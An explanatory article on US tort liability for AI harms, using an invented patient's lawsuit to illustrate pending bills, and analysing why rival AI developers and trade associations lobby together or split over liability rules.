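# Industry Opposition to AI Liability Rules and the Role of Trade Associations

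## What is a liability rule, and what counts as opposing one together?

A liability rule decides when a person who has been harmed can make someone else pay for it, and what that person must prove first. In the United States, most of these rules belong to tort law, the law of wrongs between private parties, which state judges have developed case by case. Nearly all of tort law predates modern AI but still applies to it. Since 2025, members of Congress have drafted several bills that would change how it applies. The bills matter most to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

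### How a person harmed by AI can sue today

The AI system itself can't be the defendant. Tort law treats it as an object, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) compares it to a dog, which can injure people but can't bear responsibility for the damage. Some scholars would treat the system like an employee, because employers are liable for torts their employees commit at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, so a court would first have to decide what counts as a tort by software. That leaves the companies behind the system, which can be held liable in two main ways.

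Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused her loss. The group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three suits against OpenAI in October on this theory. The hard part is deciding how much care is reasonable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a formula, used by some scholars and disputed by others, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L.

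Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took care. Its most common form, strict product liability, still requires the claimant to prove a defect in the product. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts adopted it in the mid-twentieth century because injured people struggled to prove what a manufacturer had done wrong. It works best for manufacturing defects, where one unit among many is faulty. An AI developer serves much the same model to everyone, so a claimant usually has to argue that the design or the lack of a warning made it defective. In many states, a design claim requires showing that a reasonable alternative design existed, so the court weighs risks against precautions much as it would in a negligence case.

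English law takes a similar approach. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (an expert group whose statements don't bind courts) concluded that there is generally no liability for AI harm without negligence, except under the 1987 statute on defective products, and it is unclear how that statute applies to software.

### One claim, from injury to judgment

In an invented case, Ruth Alder is 71 and takes a blood thinner. Her home-care agency runs a night-time chat assistant that it built on a frontier developer's model. She asks the assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for her knee, and it answers yes. She takes it, bleeds internally, and spends three weeks in hospital. Her medical bills come to $400,000, and her lawyers put her pain and suffering at $600,000. She sues the agency and the developer for negligence and for a defective product.

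The developer first asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it sold nothing to Ruth and that a chatbot's answer is speech or a service rather than a product. It might also invoke Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, though Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, report general agreement that the statute doesn't cover generative AI. Some recent cases help Ruth on the other points. A New York trial court let product-liability and negligence claims about TikTok's parent company and its algorithm go forward, as *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) notes. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman over Instagram and YouTube, as The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reported. Her lawyers focused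 on features such as infinite scroll rather than the posts she saw, a choice that Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, called crucial. Ruth's lawyers likewise focus their complaint on the missing drug-interaction check, which was a design decision, and the judge lets the case proceed.

The next step is discovery, when each side must hand over documents and make its staff available for questioning. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a possible case in which a company ships its product with the safety features switched off to keep users engaged, and its engineers admit this under oath. Suppose Ruth's lawyers similarly find that the developer had a medication filter but left it off by default, and that the agency never turned it on.

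Even so, she may lose. Suppose leaving the filter on would have cost the developer $300,000 a year in lost users, and a bleed like Ruth's costs $1 million. If the yearly chance of such a bleed without the filter was 20%, P × L is $200,000, which is less than $300,000, so the developer acted reasonably. If the chance was 40%, P × L is $400,000 and the developer was negligent. Nobody measured the chance, and the developer will add that nobody could have, since a general-purpose model behaves in ways its makers can't fully predict. *When AI output tips to bad* argues against that defence for one kind of error, the invented legal citation. It argues that if fabrication can be calculated from a model's architecture and input, it is a foreseeable engineering risk.

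Causation is even harder to prove, because the claimant must show that the filter would have caught this particular answer. The model might answer the same question differently on a second try, the agency added its own instructions, and the developer may have retired that version by the time an expert can test it. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a "black box" of billions of numbers, in which a claimant can hardly identify the faulty part. If Ruth had tricked the assistant into bypassing a refusal (a jailbreak), the developer would also argue that her act broke the chain of causation. Much depends on whether anyone kept the chat logs. *Acting with AI* (2026), which mostly favours examining who planned what, concedes that strict liability compensates victims better where such evidence is truly missing.

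Suppose the jury finds for Ruth and splits the fault: 50% to the developer, 30% to the agency, and 20% to Ruth, who ignored the leaflet in the ibuprofen box. Most states would reduce her $1 million in damages to $800,000. A few would give her nothing, because under the old rule of contributory negligence any fault by the victim defeats the claim. Many states also bar recovery if the victim's share passes roughly half, and jurors may adjust their percentages to avoid that bar. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites a finding by Best and Donohue that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put the victim above half than juries in states without one, though this may be because weak claims in those states never reach trial.

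She then has to collect the money. Under joint and several liability, she can demand the full $800,000 from either company. Without it, each company pays only its own share, so she gets $500,000 if the agency goes under. Bankruptcy is a real risk. Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families had sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The agency may also be unable to pass its costs on. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

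Many such cases end before a court rules. Character.AI and Google settled two suits over teenagers' deaths on undisclosed terms, without admitting liability. Settlements leave later claimants with no ruling to rely on, which is partly why Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found so few precedents on who pays when an AI agent does damage.

### What the bills fight over

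Each stage of Ruth's case is something a legislature can change, and most fights over AI liability bills come down to six choices.

The standard of care is the most visible part of a liability rule. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill on hacking by AI agents, would make developers liable for failing to implement "reasonable safeguards", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. That standard is close to negligence. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, goes much further and would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring proof of a defect. It would probably not help Ruth, whose injury is serious but not catastrophic.

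The burden of proof can matter more than the standard of liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that under Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, a claimant challenging a "manifestly unreasonable" design would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. The European Union's abandoned AI Liability Directive also would have mainly changed rules of proof.

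A private right of action lets individuals, not only the government, sue under a statute. Ruth doesn't need one for her tort claim, but without one she couldn't enforce any new duty that a statute created. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that would treat AI systems as products, gives individuals a federal right to sue alongside state attorneys general. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer (the business that puts the system to use, here the agency) could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent. The developer would then be Ruth's only defendant.

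Damages caps limit what a winning claimant receives. A $250,000 cap on pain and suffering would reduce Ruth's $1 million to $650,000 before any deduction for her own fault. Companies can also write caps into contracts, but Blackburn's draft would make terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this the carrot, lawsuits the stick, and no-fault compensation funds the net. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would protect developers that publish a model card (a public description of a model and its limits) and key design specifications. According to the business news site PYMNTS, the protection covers only use by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Ruth typed her question herself, so the bill wouldn't block her claim.

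Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could end her case or leave it untouched, depending on how the federal law is worded. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft, would for three years displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft expressly keeps state laws of general application. Ordinary negligence law is one of those.

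### Opposing a bill and opposing liability

A company can fight any of these provisions and still accept that it should pay for harm it causes. If a strict liability bill fails, Ruth still has the same claim she had before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks want developers to bear financial responsibility and, in Eastland's account, argue that existing liability law would achieve this better than new rules. Some scholars object to a single rule for similar reasons. *Rethinking Robot Liability* rejects strict liability across the board, and Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or a new statute depending on the setting. An objection can also be limited to one clause. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act would cover harms that happened before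 its passage if the suit was filed afterward, and a developer might accept everything else in the bill.

Still, the distinction is convenient for defendants. Existing law is hard to use against an AI developer, for all the reasons Ruth's lawyers ran into, and a company that praises it may be doing so because it is hard to use. Supporting a bill can also amount to opposing liability, if the bill contains a broad enough shield. A rough test is whether Ruth would be worse off than she is today if the company got everything it asked for. Two trade associations (organisations that companies fund to represent their shared interests), the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, openly support the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. By this test their support does her little harm, but backing a bill that displaced all state tort claims against AI developers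 would do much more.

### Four kinds of acting together

"Together" is also ambiguous. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley objected to proposals for an antitrust exemption and for companies to help write their own regulations, saying "No to them colluding any further." People use "colluding" for at least four kinds of conduct, which differ in whether the companies have agreed on anything and, if so, on what.

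| Form | Have the companies agreed? | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel conduct | Perhaps not | Anything rivals might do alike |
| Open joint advocacy | Yes, in public | What government should do |
| Joint defence | Yes, often in a confidential written agreement | Lawsuits they already face |
| Agreement on business conduct | Yes, usually in secret | How each will treat its own customers and claimants |

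US law protects joint efforts to influence government (petitioning immunity, or the Noerr-Pennington doctrine), but that protection doesn't cover a private agreement about how to do business. Being defendants in the same case proves little about whether companies are acting together. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that Meta and YouTube were co-defendants in the California social media case, but the judge grew frustrated with Meta for rearguing a point the court had already rejected several times, while finding that YouTube had "very reasonably" saved it for appeal.

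Five short cases, all invented, show where the lines fall.

Two developers might write to the same senator in the same week, each warning that strict liability will drive research abroad, without having spoken to each other. This is parallel conduct, and it is unsurprising, because the bill threatens both companies in the same way and each can read the other's past letters. Identical wording could point to coordination. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The states had coordinated and shared counsel.

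When an association lobbies against a bill that one of its members supports, the lobbying is open joint advocacy by the association and the members that back its position. It would be wrong to attribute that position to the dissenter, though its dues help pay for the campaign. If the dissenter disagrees publicly, that is defection, a break with the industry's common position. If it keeps quiet, outsiders can't tell it from a supporter, and it benefits from whatever the association wins.

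Two developers face the same wrongful-death suit, and their lawyers sign an agreement to share documents and hire one expert witness. Eight months later, one developer settles. Their cooperation still counts as joint defence, even though the settlement ended it.

One developer adds a clause to its standard contract that makes business customers responsible for the AI's errors. Within two months, three rivals copy the clause from the company's website. Although this is business conduct, it is still parallel conduct, because copying a public document requires no agreement. An email in which one rival promised to adopt the clause if the others did would make it more than parallel conduct, even if the clauses were identical.

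If the heads of five developers promise one another that none of them will settle an injury claim for the next three years, whatever its merits, they have made an agreement on business conduct, even though it sounds like litigation strategy. Each company has given up its own judgement about claims in which the other four aren't defendants. If Ruth sued one of them, she would be negotiating with a company that had promised not to settle, and she wouldn't know it. Co-defendants who agree not to settle a single shared case are closer to joint defence, though that label gets harder to justify the longer the promise lasts and the more cases it covers.

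## Why would rival AI developers oppose liability rules together, and what would divide them?

A developer that pays to defeat a liability bill also benefits its rivals, which escape the bill whether or not they paid. Economists call such a benefit a collective good because, once one member of a group has it, nobody can keep the others from enjoying it. Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that a shared interest isn't enough for a group to provide such a good, since each member would prefer that the others paid. In a group of thousands, nobody notices one missing contribution, so self-interested members withhold theirs and the group gets nothing.

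Smaller groups are more likely to act together. A member will pay the whole cost of a shared gain itself if its own share of the gain is greater than that cost. Olson called a group "privileged" if it has at least one such member. If it has none, but the members are few enough to notice when one of them stops paying, the group is "intermediate", and he thought theory couldn't settle whether it would act.

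### A campaign against a bill, in numbers

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that five developers face a bill that would cost each of them $120 million, and that a $20 million campaign would cut its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The campaign is worth $12 million to each developer (10% of $120 million), so none will pay for it alone. It is worth $60 million to all five together, and if they split the cost, each pays $4 million and comes out $8 million ahead. In Olson's terms this is an intermediate group, since each developer gets a fifth of the gain and would need more than a third to pay for the campaign alone.

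Each developer would gain more by letting the others pay. A developer that stops contributing keeps its $12 million of protection and saves $4 million. The remaining four would continue at $5 million each, because ending the campaign would cost them more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this situation, in which a subgroup that gains from paying can't punish the free riders by quitting without harming itself. With these figures, two developers are enough to sustain the campaign. Each would pay $10 million for $12 million of protection, and neither could quit without ending the campaign.

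Now suppose one developer expects to win customers under the bill and publicly supports it. Senators take the industry's warnings less seriously once one of its members has contradicted them, and the campaign cuts the bill's chance of passing by only 5 points. The four remaining developers together gain $24 million, so they continue the campaign. If another developer defects, the remaining three together gain $18 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so they stop.

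| Who pays | Cut in the bill's chance | Payers' combined gain | Gain minus the $20m cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 10 points | $12m | −$8m |
| All five | 10 points | $60m | +$40m |
| Two, while three quietly pay nothing | 10 points | $24m | +$4m |
| Four, while one backs the bill | 5 points | $24m | +$4m |
| Three, while two back the bill | 5 points | $18m | −$2m |

The campaign can survive three free riders but only one defector. Defection is also rarer than free riding, because a developer must gain more from it than from staying silent. A silent developer gets the full 10 points of protection for free. It would give up half of that only if it preferred the bill to pass, which here means that the bill would bring it more than $120 million in new business. Goodwill from regulators or the public could lower that threshold, since the developer would keep the goodwill even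 if the bill failed.

The example does not count the business that the remaining companies could lose to the defector, which would give them more reason to stay together. If the defector takes $140 million of business evenly from the other four, each of them stands to lose $155 million. Three of them would still gain about $23 million from the campaign, so the second defection would not end it.

Developers may also differ in their exposure. If the total stays at $600 million but one developer stands to lose $240 million and the others $90 million each, the campaign becomes worth $24 million to the most exposed developer, which will pay for all of it while the others contribute nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and he thought it might help explain why large countries seemed to bear a disproportionate share of NATO's costs.

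### When a company wants the rule its rivals fear

Olson also explained how rivals in a market can be allies in a lobby. When a cartel holds up a price, every sale one firm makes is a sale another loses, so each firm would like the others to leave the market. A company's benefit from a lobbying victory doesn't shrink when more companies share it, so a lobby welcomes new members. This reasoning depends on the law treating the companies roughly alike. If a liability rule moves customers from one developer to another, the developers are again competing over a fixed amount of business.

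Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, gave the conditions under which a company gains from a rule that costs it money. They considered one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A costly rule makes the small firms cut output, which lets the price rise, and the dominant firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Their condition, slightly rearranged, is:

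ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer), and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers and the small firms, respectively, respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the right-hand side is half of ΔMC. A rule that adds $10 a month to the small firms' cost of serving a customer then raises the price by $5 a month, and the dominant firm gains if the rule costs it less than $5 a month per customer.

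How well this fits AI liability depends on what the bill contains. Writing a safety plan or keeping records costs a company roughly the same whether it has a million customers or a hundred million, so these duties burden small developers more. Damages, however, grow with the number of people using the product. A small company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a large judgment may cost it less than it would cost Google. A large developer could therefore support a bill that consists mostly of paperwork, but probably not one that consists mostly of damages.

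Under some conditions, frontier developers would have a reason to support a liability rule together. According to Salop and Scheffman, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can still raise the industry's profits if newcomers find it hard to enter, buyers don't cut back much when prices rise, and marginal costs rise more than average costs. Developers would have to believe that buyers will accept higher prices and that no cheaper competitor can enter, and both are uncertain in a market this young.

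### Do concentrated industries really lobby together?

*Competition and Political Organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2012) used US lobbying disclosures to calculate how much of each sector's spending on trade issues came from single firms and how much from trade associations. Sectors with many competing firms and similar products relied more on associations, while firms in concentrated sectors with distinctive products tended to lobby alone. This evidence from trade policy contradicts the expectation that industries with few firms will lobby together more because small groups organise more easily.

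In one comparison, sectors whose products were hardest to substitute had a share of firm-by-firm spending only about 4 to 6 percentage points higher, though the underlying tendency estimated by the model, which can fall outside the 0% to 100% range, differed by 18 to 28 points. The results held up after controlling for sector size and geography, but they are still correlations.

Bombardini and Trebbi explain the pattern with tariffs. A firm can lobby for a tariff that covers only its own product, or help fund lobbying for one that covers the whole sector. If customers would readily switch to another domestic brand, a tariff on one product raises its price and drives them away, so the firm prefers the common tariff. A firm with a distinctive product keeps its customers and may as well lobby alone.

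This explanation doesn't apply to liability. A tariff lets a firm charge more, while relief from liability cuts its costs. An exemption that covered only one developer's kind of model would be most valuable to that developer if customers switched easily, because the developer could undercut every rival that still bore the cost. So although firms with near-identical products have a reason to lobby together for tariffs, they may have a reason to seek liability exemptions separately.

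The study also measured who paid for lobbying, not whether the firms agreed. If five developers each sent their own lobbyists to oppose the same bill, Bombardini and Trebbi would count that as individual lobbying, even though senators would hear the same message from all five. Their finding therefore doesn't show that firms in concentrated industries disagree more, but it does weaken the assumption that a few large companies will naturally act through an association, since a company that can afford its own lobbyists has less need of one.

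### One defendant's case is everyone's case

A lawsuit against one developer can also affect its rivals. If an appeals court holds that a chatbot's answer is a product, the trial courts beneath it must follow that ruling in every later case, whichever developer is being sued. A jury verdict binds only the parties, but other claimants' lawyers can learn from it how much a jury may award.

Documents disclosed in one lawsuit can similarly hurt other developers. Suppose that Ruth Alder, the patient harmed by the chat assistant, uses them to prove in open court that the developer's engineers built a medication filter cheaply and left it off. Someone who later sues a different developer can't use this to show what that developer knew. She can still argue that the precaution was cheap and available, and a negligence claim depends largely on the cost of the precaution.

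*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) is the best-known account of how defendants deal with this. It divides the people who use courts into one-shotters, such as the victim of a car accident, and repeat players, such as the driver's insurer. A one-shotter cares about the money at stake in her case. A repeat player expects many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them, and has enough resources to plan for the long run. It is therefore worthwhile for repeat players to "play for rules": to lobby for favourable law, settle cases that would produce bad precedents, and fight those likely to produce good ones. Over time, precedents tend to favour them. Galanter also cited Olson to suggest that repeat players should find it easier to coordinate because there are few of them.

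His example of selective litigation is the US government, which took about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, only slightly above the roughly two-thirds that appellants won across all cases there.

A precedent can help or harm all defendants, so a developer that considers only its own interest will sometimes litigate a case that its rivals need it to settle. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer can settle with Ruth for $1.5 million or go to trial at an expected cost of $1 million. The trial also carries a one-in-ten chance of a ruling that would cost each of the five developers $4 million in later cases. The developer's own expected cost from a trial is therefore $1.4 million, so it goes to trial. The expected cost to all five is $3 million, so the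 other four would be better off paying just over $100,000 between them towards the settlement.

Developers may also clash if one that is short of cash settles a case its rivals think it would win, because the amount becomes a benchmark. Galanter assumed that settlements set no precedent, but added that they have a kind of precedent value where claimants' lawyers share information, as he had heard they did in car accident cases. Lawyers suing AI companies are well placed to do the same, since one group, Tech Justice Law, filed three suits against OpenAI in a single month. A settlement can hurt the other defendants even more if it requires the settling company to hand over documents or testify, as the cigarette maker Liggett agreed to do in the 1990s.

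That makes joint defence more fragile than joint lobbying. Olson observed that where a plan needs every member to take part, any one can hold out for a larger share of the gain. Lobbying can succeed without a few members, but a joint defence that depends on keeping certain documents private, or on nobody settling, can fail when a single member leaves. The member most likely to leave also knows how much the others need it to stay. Differences among defendants also helped to break up joint defence in the asbestos cases.

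Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, call Galanter's article perhaps the most influential ever published in its field, but scholars disagree about how much of his theory has been confirmed. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports a large body of research in which repeat players do better. Much of that research uses organisations as a stand-in for repeat players and individuals for one-shotters. Organisations might win because they are richer or have stronger cases, even if repetition doesn't matter. *A Classic at 25* replies that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing is important to litigation.

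Not every AI company is a repeat player in litigation. A small chatbot company sued by several families at once could have its whole business at stake. Even a very large developer would behave more like a one-shotter if it faced a claim over a catastrophe big enough to ruin it, because it would put surviving the case ahead of shaping precedent.

### What favours unity and what favours division

Olson, Galanter and the economists wrote about other industries, so applying their work to AI developers gives predictions that the record may or may not support.

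Five companies can act together more easily than a large group because each can see whether the others are contributing. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, adds that small groups can use selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties aimed at individual members, to get them to contribute. But the advantage shrinks when the other side is organised too. In Olson's account, single industries often won tax loopholes and tariffs because nobody organised against them, while business as a whole failed to stop welfare laws and progressive taxation because organised labour and other large groups opposed it. AI liability already has organised supporters, including state attorneys general, advocacy groups and several senators.

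Similar exposure also helps companies stay united, because those that would lose about the same amount from the same clause have little to bargain over. Unequal exposure makes it more likely that someone will pay for a campaign, as the developer with $240 million at stake did, but it also gives the less exposed companies more reason to leave, so a well-funded group may still lack a common position.

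Safety records could divide developers more than anything else on this list. A company whose products cause half as much harm would lose perhaps $60 million under the bill instead of $120 million, so the campaign is worth only $6 million to it. It may also hope to win customers from a rival with a worse record, and people suing that rival can cite the safer company's precautions as evidence of what the rival could have done. But no developer can be sure its good record will last. A model used by hundreds of millions of people can injure someone in a way that nobody tested for, so even a cautious company may prefer weak liability for everyone to strict liability that it expects to survive.

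A developer with a large insurance policy has less reason to spend money fighting a liability bill, at least until its premiums rise. Its insurer often has a say in whether to settle a case, and the insurer's long-term interests may not include protecting other developers from a precedent. A bill that made insurance compulsory would divide companies that can afford cover from those that can't.

Differences in wealth also divide companies. A start-up with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, even if the judgment is for $1 billion. If the state applies joint and several liability, a wealthy developer sued alongside it may have to pay the rest. The wealthy company therefore has more reason to fight for a rule under which each defendant pays only its own share. The start-up has more reason to worry about legal defense costs, which can put it out of business before any verdict.

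The choice between open and closed models could also divide developers. Anyone can download an open model, alter it and run it elsewhere. Its developer can't add a missing filter to those copies afterwards, and usually has no logs of what the model told a user. A rule that made developers pay for what others do with their models would therefore burden developers of open models most. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers can monitor use, and might accept or even welcome such a rule. An exemption for open models would reverse their positions, so the two are likely to disagree over that clause even if they agree about the rest of the bill. Frontier developers have already split over a bill in Illinois.

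Finally, liability rules can divide developers from the businesses that use their models. Trade policy creates a similar conflict, since a tariff on steel helps steelmakers and hurts carmakers. *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* modelled competing lobbying by producers of inputs and the industries that buy them, and found support for the model in data from more than 40 countries. In Ruth's case, the jury assigned 30% of the fault to her home-care agency and 50% to the developer. A rule that lets the agency leave the case whenever the developer is solvent could shift $300,000 of her $1 million loss from the agency to the developer, so the agency would support it and the developer would oppose it.

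They share an interest in limiting the claim itself, since both would benefit from a cap on damages or a heavier burden of proof for Ruth. An association that represents both kinds of company can campaign for these changes without upsetting either, but it will struggle to take a position on which kind should pay.

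## How does a trade association organise opposition?

A trade association turns the separate interests of its members into one public position and spends their money promoting it. Most American associations are non-profit corporations with a board and a paid staff. They seldom publish their dues or voting rules, so outsiders learn most about how they make decisions from disputes between a member and the rest.

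### From members' interests to a public position

Dues usually rise with a company's revenue, and the companies that pay most tend to sit on the board. Google, Apple and Amazon hold board seats at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and Amazon's representative is vice chairman, according to CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives*. Smaller companies can get seats too. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) announced that Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, had become a member and that Cohere's director of legal had joined the BSA board.

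Dues also buy services that only members get. Besides lobbying, TechNet offers companies direct contact with policymakers and help in getting their views to reporters, according to *Our Story*. These are selective incentives in Olson's sense, because a developer that never joined would have to arrange its own contact with the governor's staff.

Committees of the members' lobbyists and lawyers do most of the work on particular bills. Typically the association's staff spot a bill and compare it with principles the members have approved. TechNet publishes such principles for state policy every year, and in its 2025 set it asked states to use their existing legal powers before creating new ones for AI. The staff then draft a letter and send it to the members' committee with a deadline for comments. Members ask for changes, and staff often take silence as agreement. The board steps in if the committee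 cannot agree.

Suppose an association has 40 members. Three build frontier models, 15 build products on top of those models, and 22 do neither. A bill would impose strict liability on everyone in the supply chain, create a private right of action, and release the product-makers from a lawsuit whenever the developer can pay. All 18 companies that could be sued dislike the first two provisions. On the third, the 15 product-makers would outvote the three developers, but the developers pay a large share of the dues and could leave. The staff therefore write a letter attacking only the first two provisions, so readers can't tell that the members disagree about which of them should pay.

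When members disagree, the association's mildest option is to leave out the disputed point. It can also stay neutral on the whole bill, as TechNet eventually did on Texas's 2025 AI law, according to TechNet's *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*. Or it can overrule the dissenter. In September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) urged Congress to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three and quit ITI, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. An ITI spokesperson attributed the departure to the members' "broad consensus position" and added that "our membership is aligned". Consensus at ITI evidently doesn't require unanimity. By leaving, Anthropic also gave up its say in what ITI does about liability.

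### Why a company may want the association to speak

The simplest reason to join a trade association is cost, since few companies can keep lobbyists in all fifty state capitals. A young AI developer is also unlikely to know which committee chair matters in Connecticut. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) explained that growing companies want such groups to support them and fight bills they oppose. OpenAI joined BSA in July 2024 as it sought more influence in Washington, according to Chon's *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member* (2024).

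An association can also take positions that a company would rather not defend itself, which critics regard as its main attraction. Accountable Tech's *The Two Faces of Big Tech* compares companies' public statements on child safety with the campaigns of NetChoice, an association of online businesses. Snap, for example, endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act in January 2024, while NetChoice opposed it. Accountable Tech's *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024), written for progressive campaigners, accuses Google, Meta and X of "laundering extreme and dangerous legal theories through NetChoice".

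That is an advocacy group's language, and a company may join NetChoice for its work on sales tax and care little about its other campaigns. Snap, at least, disagreed publicly.

Speaking through an association can also protect a company from reprisals. In March 2026, ITI wrote to the defence secretary to object to his treatment of Anthropic. Many of its members sell to the Pentagon, and none of them had to sign the letter alone.

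### Who belongs to which association

The table lists the frontier developers that appear in public records as members or funders of each group. Most of these records give only examples, so a company missing from the table may still be a member or funder.

| Group | Frontier developers | Other members | Date of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Cohere, Scale AI, Zoom | 2024 or earlier (Google and Meta: January 2022) |
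| CCIA | Google | Amazon, Apple, EchoStar | Undated board list |
| NetChoice | Google, Meta | Amazon, Netflix, Airbnb, Snap | Court declaration, posted 2026 |
| Chamber of Progress | Google | Amazon, Apple | Recent years |
| BSA | OpenAI | Microsoft, Cohere, Salesforce, Oracle | June 2026 |
| ITI | OpenAI, Google (Anthropic until September 2026) | Nvidia, Amazon, Apple | March to September 2026 |
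| US Chamber of Commerce | No full public list | Companies in every industry | – |

TechNet's *Member Announcements* shows that OpenAI joined before Anthropic. The evidence for Google's and Meta's membership is older and comes from a critic, Tech Oversight, in *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024). NetChoice's general counsel named its members to a federal court under oath in *Cleland Declaration* (2026). xAI is not in the table, though Accountable Tech counted X among NetChoice's funders a year before xAI bought X.

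BSA has the longest list, naming 46 companies in a submission to European regulators (BSA, 2026). Most of them sell business software and are more likely to buy a frontier model than to train one, so OpenAI, which trains its own, is in a small minority.

Chamber of Progress, founded in 2021 by former Google lobbyist Adam Kovacevich, works differently. It says in its filings that its funders, which it calls partners, have no seat on its board and no vote or veto over its positions. This limits their control, but they still have influence because they can stop paying.

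The US Chamber of Commerce is the largest American business association, and AI developers are a small part of its membership. Its members can differ widely. Apple left in 2009 because the Chamber opposed limits on greenhouse gases. In the same period, health insurers publicly supported reform in general but gave the Chamber $86 million, through their own association, to fight a health-care bill.

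The Frontier Model Forum isn't a lobby of this kind. Its *Membership* page describes a non-profit that advances the safe development of frontier AI and asks members to prove their technical ability and commitment to safety. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the same six appear in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. The Forum unites rival developers more completely than any group in the table, but on safety practices, so membership is poor evidence that a company opposes liability rules.

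### Groups that oppose lawsuits in general

AI developers also benefit from organisations that have campaigned to limit lawsuits since long before today's chatbots existed. The American Tort Reform Association, founded in 1986, represents businesses, professional societies and other associations, and promotes state laws that cap damages or end joint and several liability. It is best known for its annual report on "judicial hellholes", the courts it considers most unfair to defendants.

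The Institute for Legal Reform, which the US Chamber founded in 1998, campaigns against class actions and against investors who fund other people's lawsuits. It also ranks the states by how corporate lawyers rate their courts. The ranking measures those lawyers' opinions, not how often courts get cases wrong, but governors and legislators cite it when they argue for new limits.

These groups can change the outcome of an AI case without mentioning AI. For instance, if Ruth Alder's state abolished joint and several liability, the developer would no longer have to cover her home-care agency's share of the damages when the agency went bankrupt.

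### The tools

Most opposition to state bills consists of letters and testimony, and an association can supply both in many states at once. Between 16 April and 1 June 2026, BSA sent letters on three bills in California, one in Colorado and two in Missouri. NetChoice testified against a Connecticut AI bill in March, and CCIA (2026) criticised Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights in April. Each letter after the first takes little work because the staff already know the arguments.

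The associations also know what other states are doing, which many legislators have no time to find out. In slides for New Mexico legislators, TechNet described AI laws in Texas, Utah, Nebraska and Colorado. It praised Nebraska for dealing with one use of AI within a wider health-insurance reform, and called Colorado's broad law an untested framework that creates significant uncertainty. This information is useful to legislators, but TechNet chose the examples and has an interest in which laws they pass.

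A coalition letter signed by several groups suggests broad agreement and takes very little effort. The number of signatures can overstate that agreement when the groups share members.

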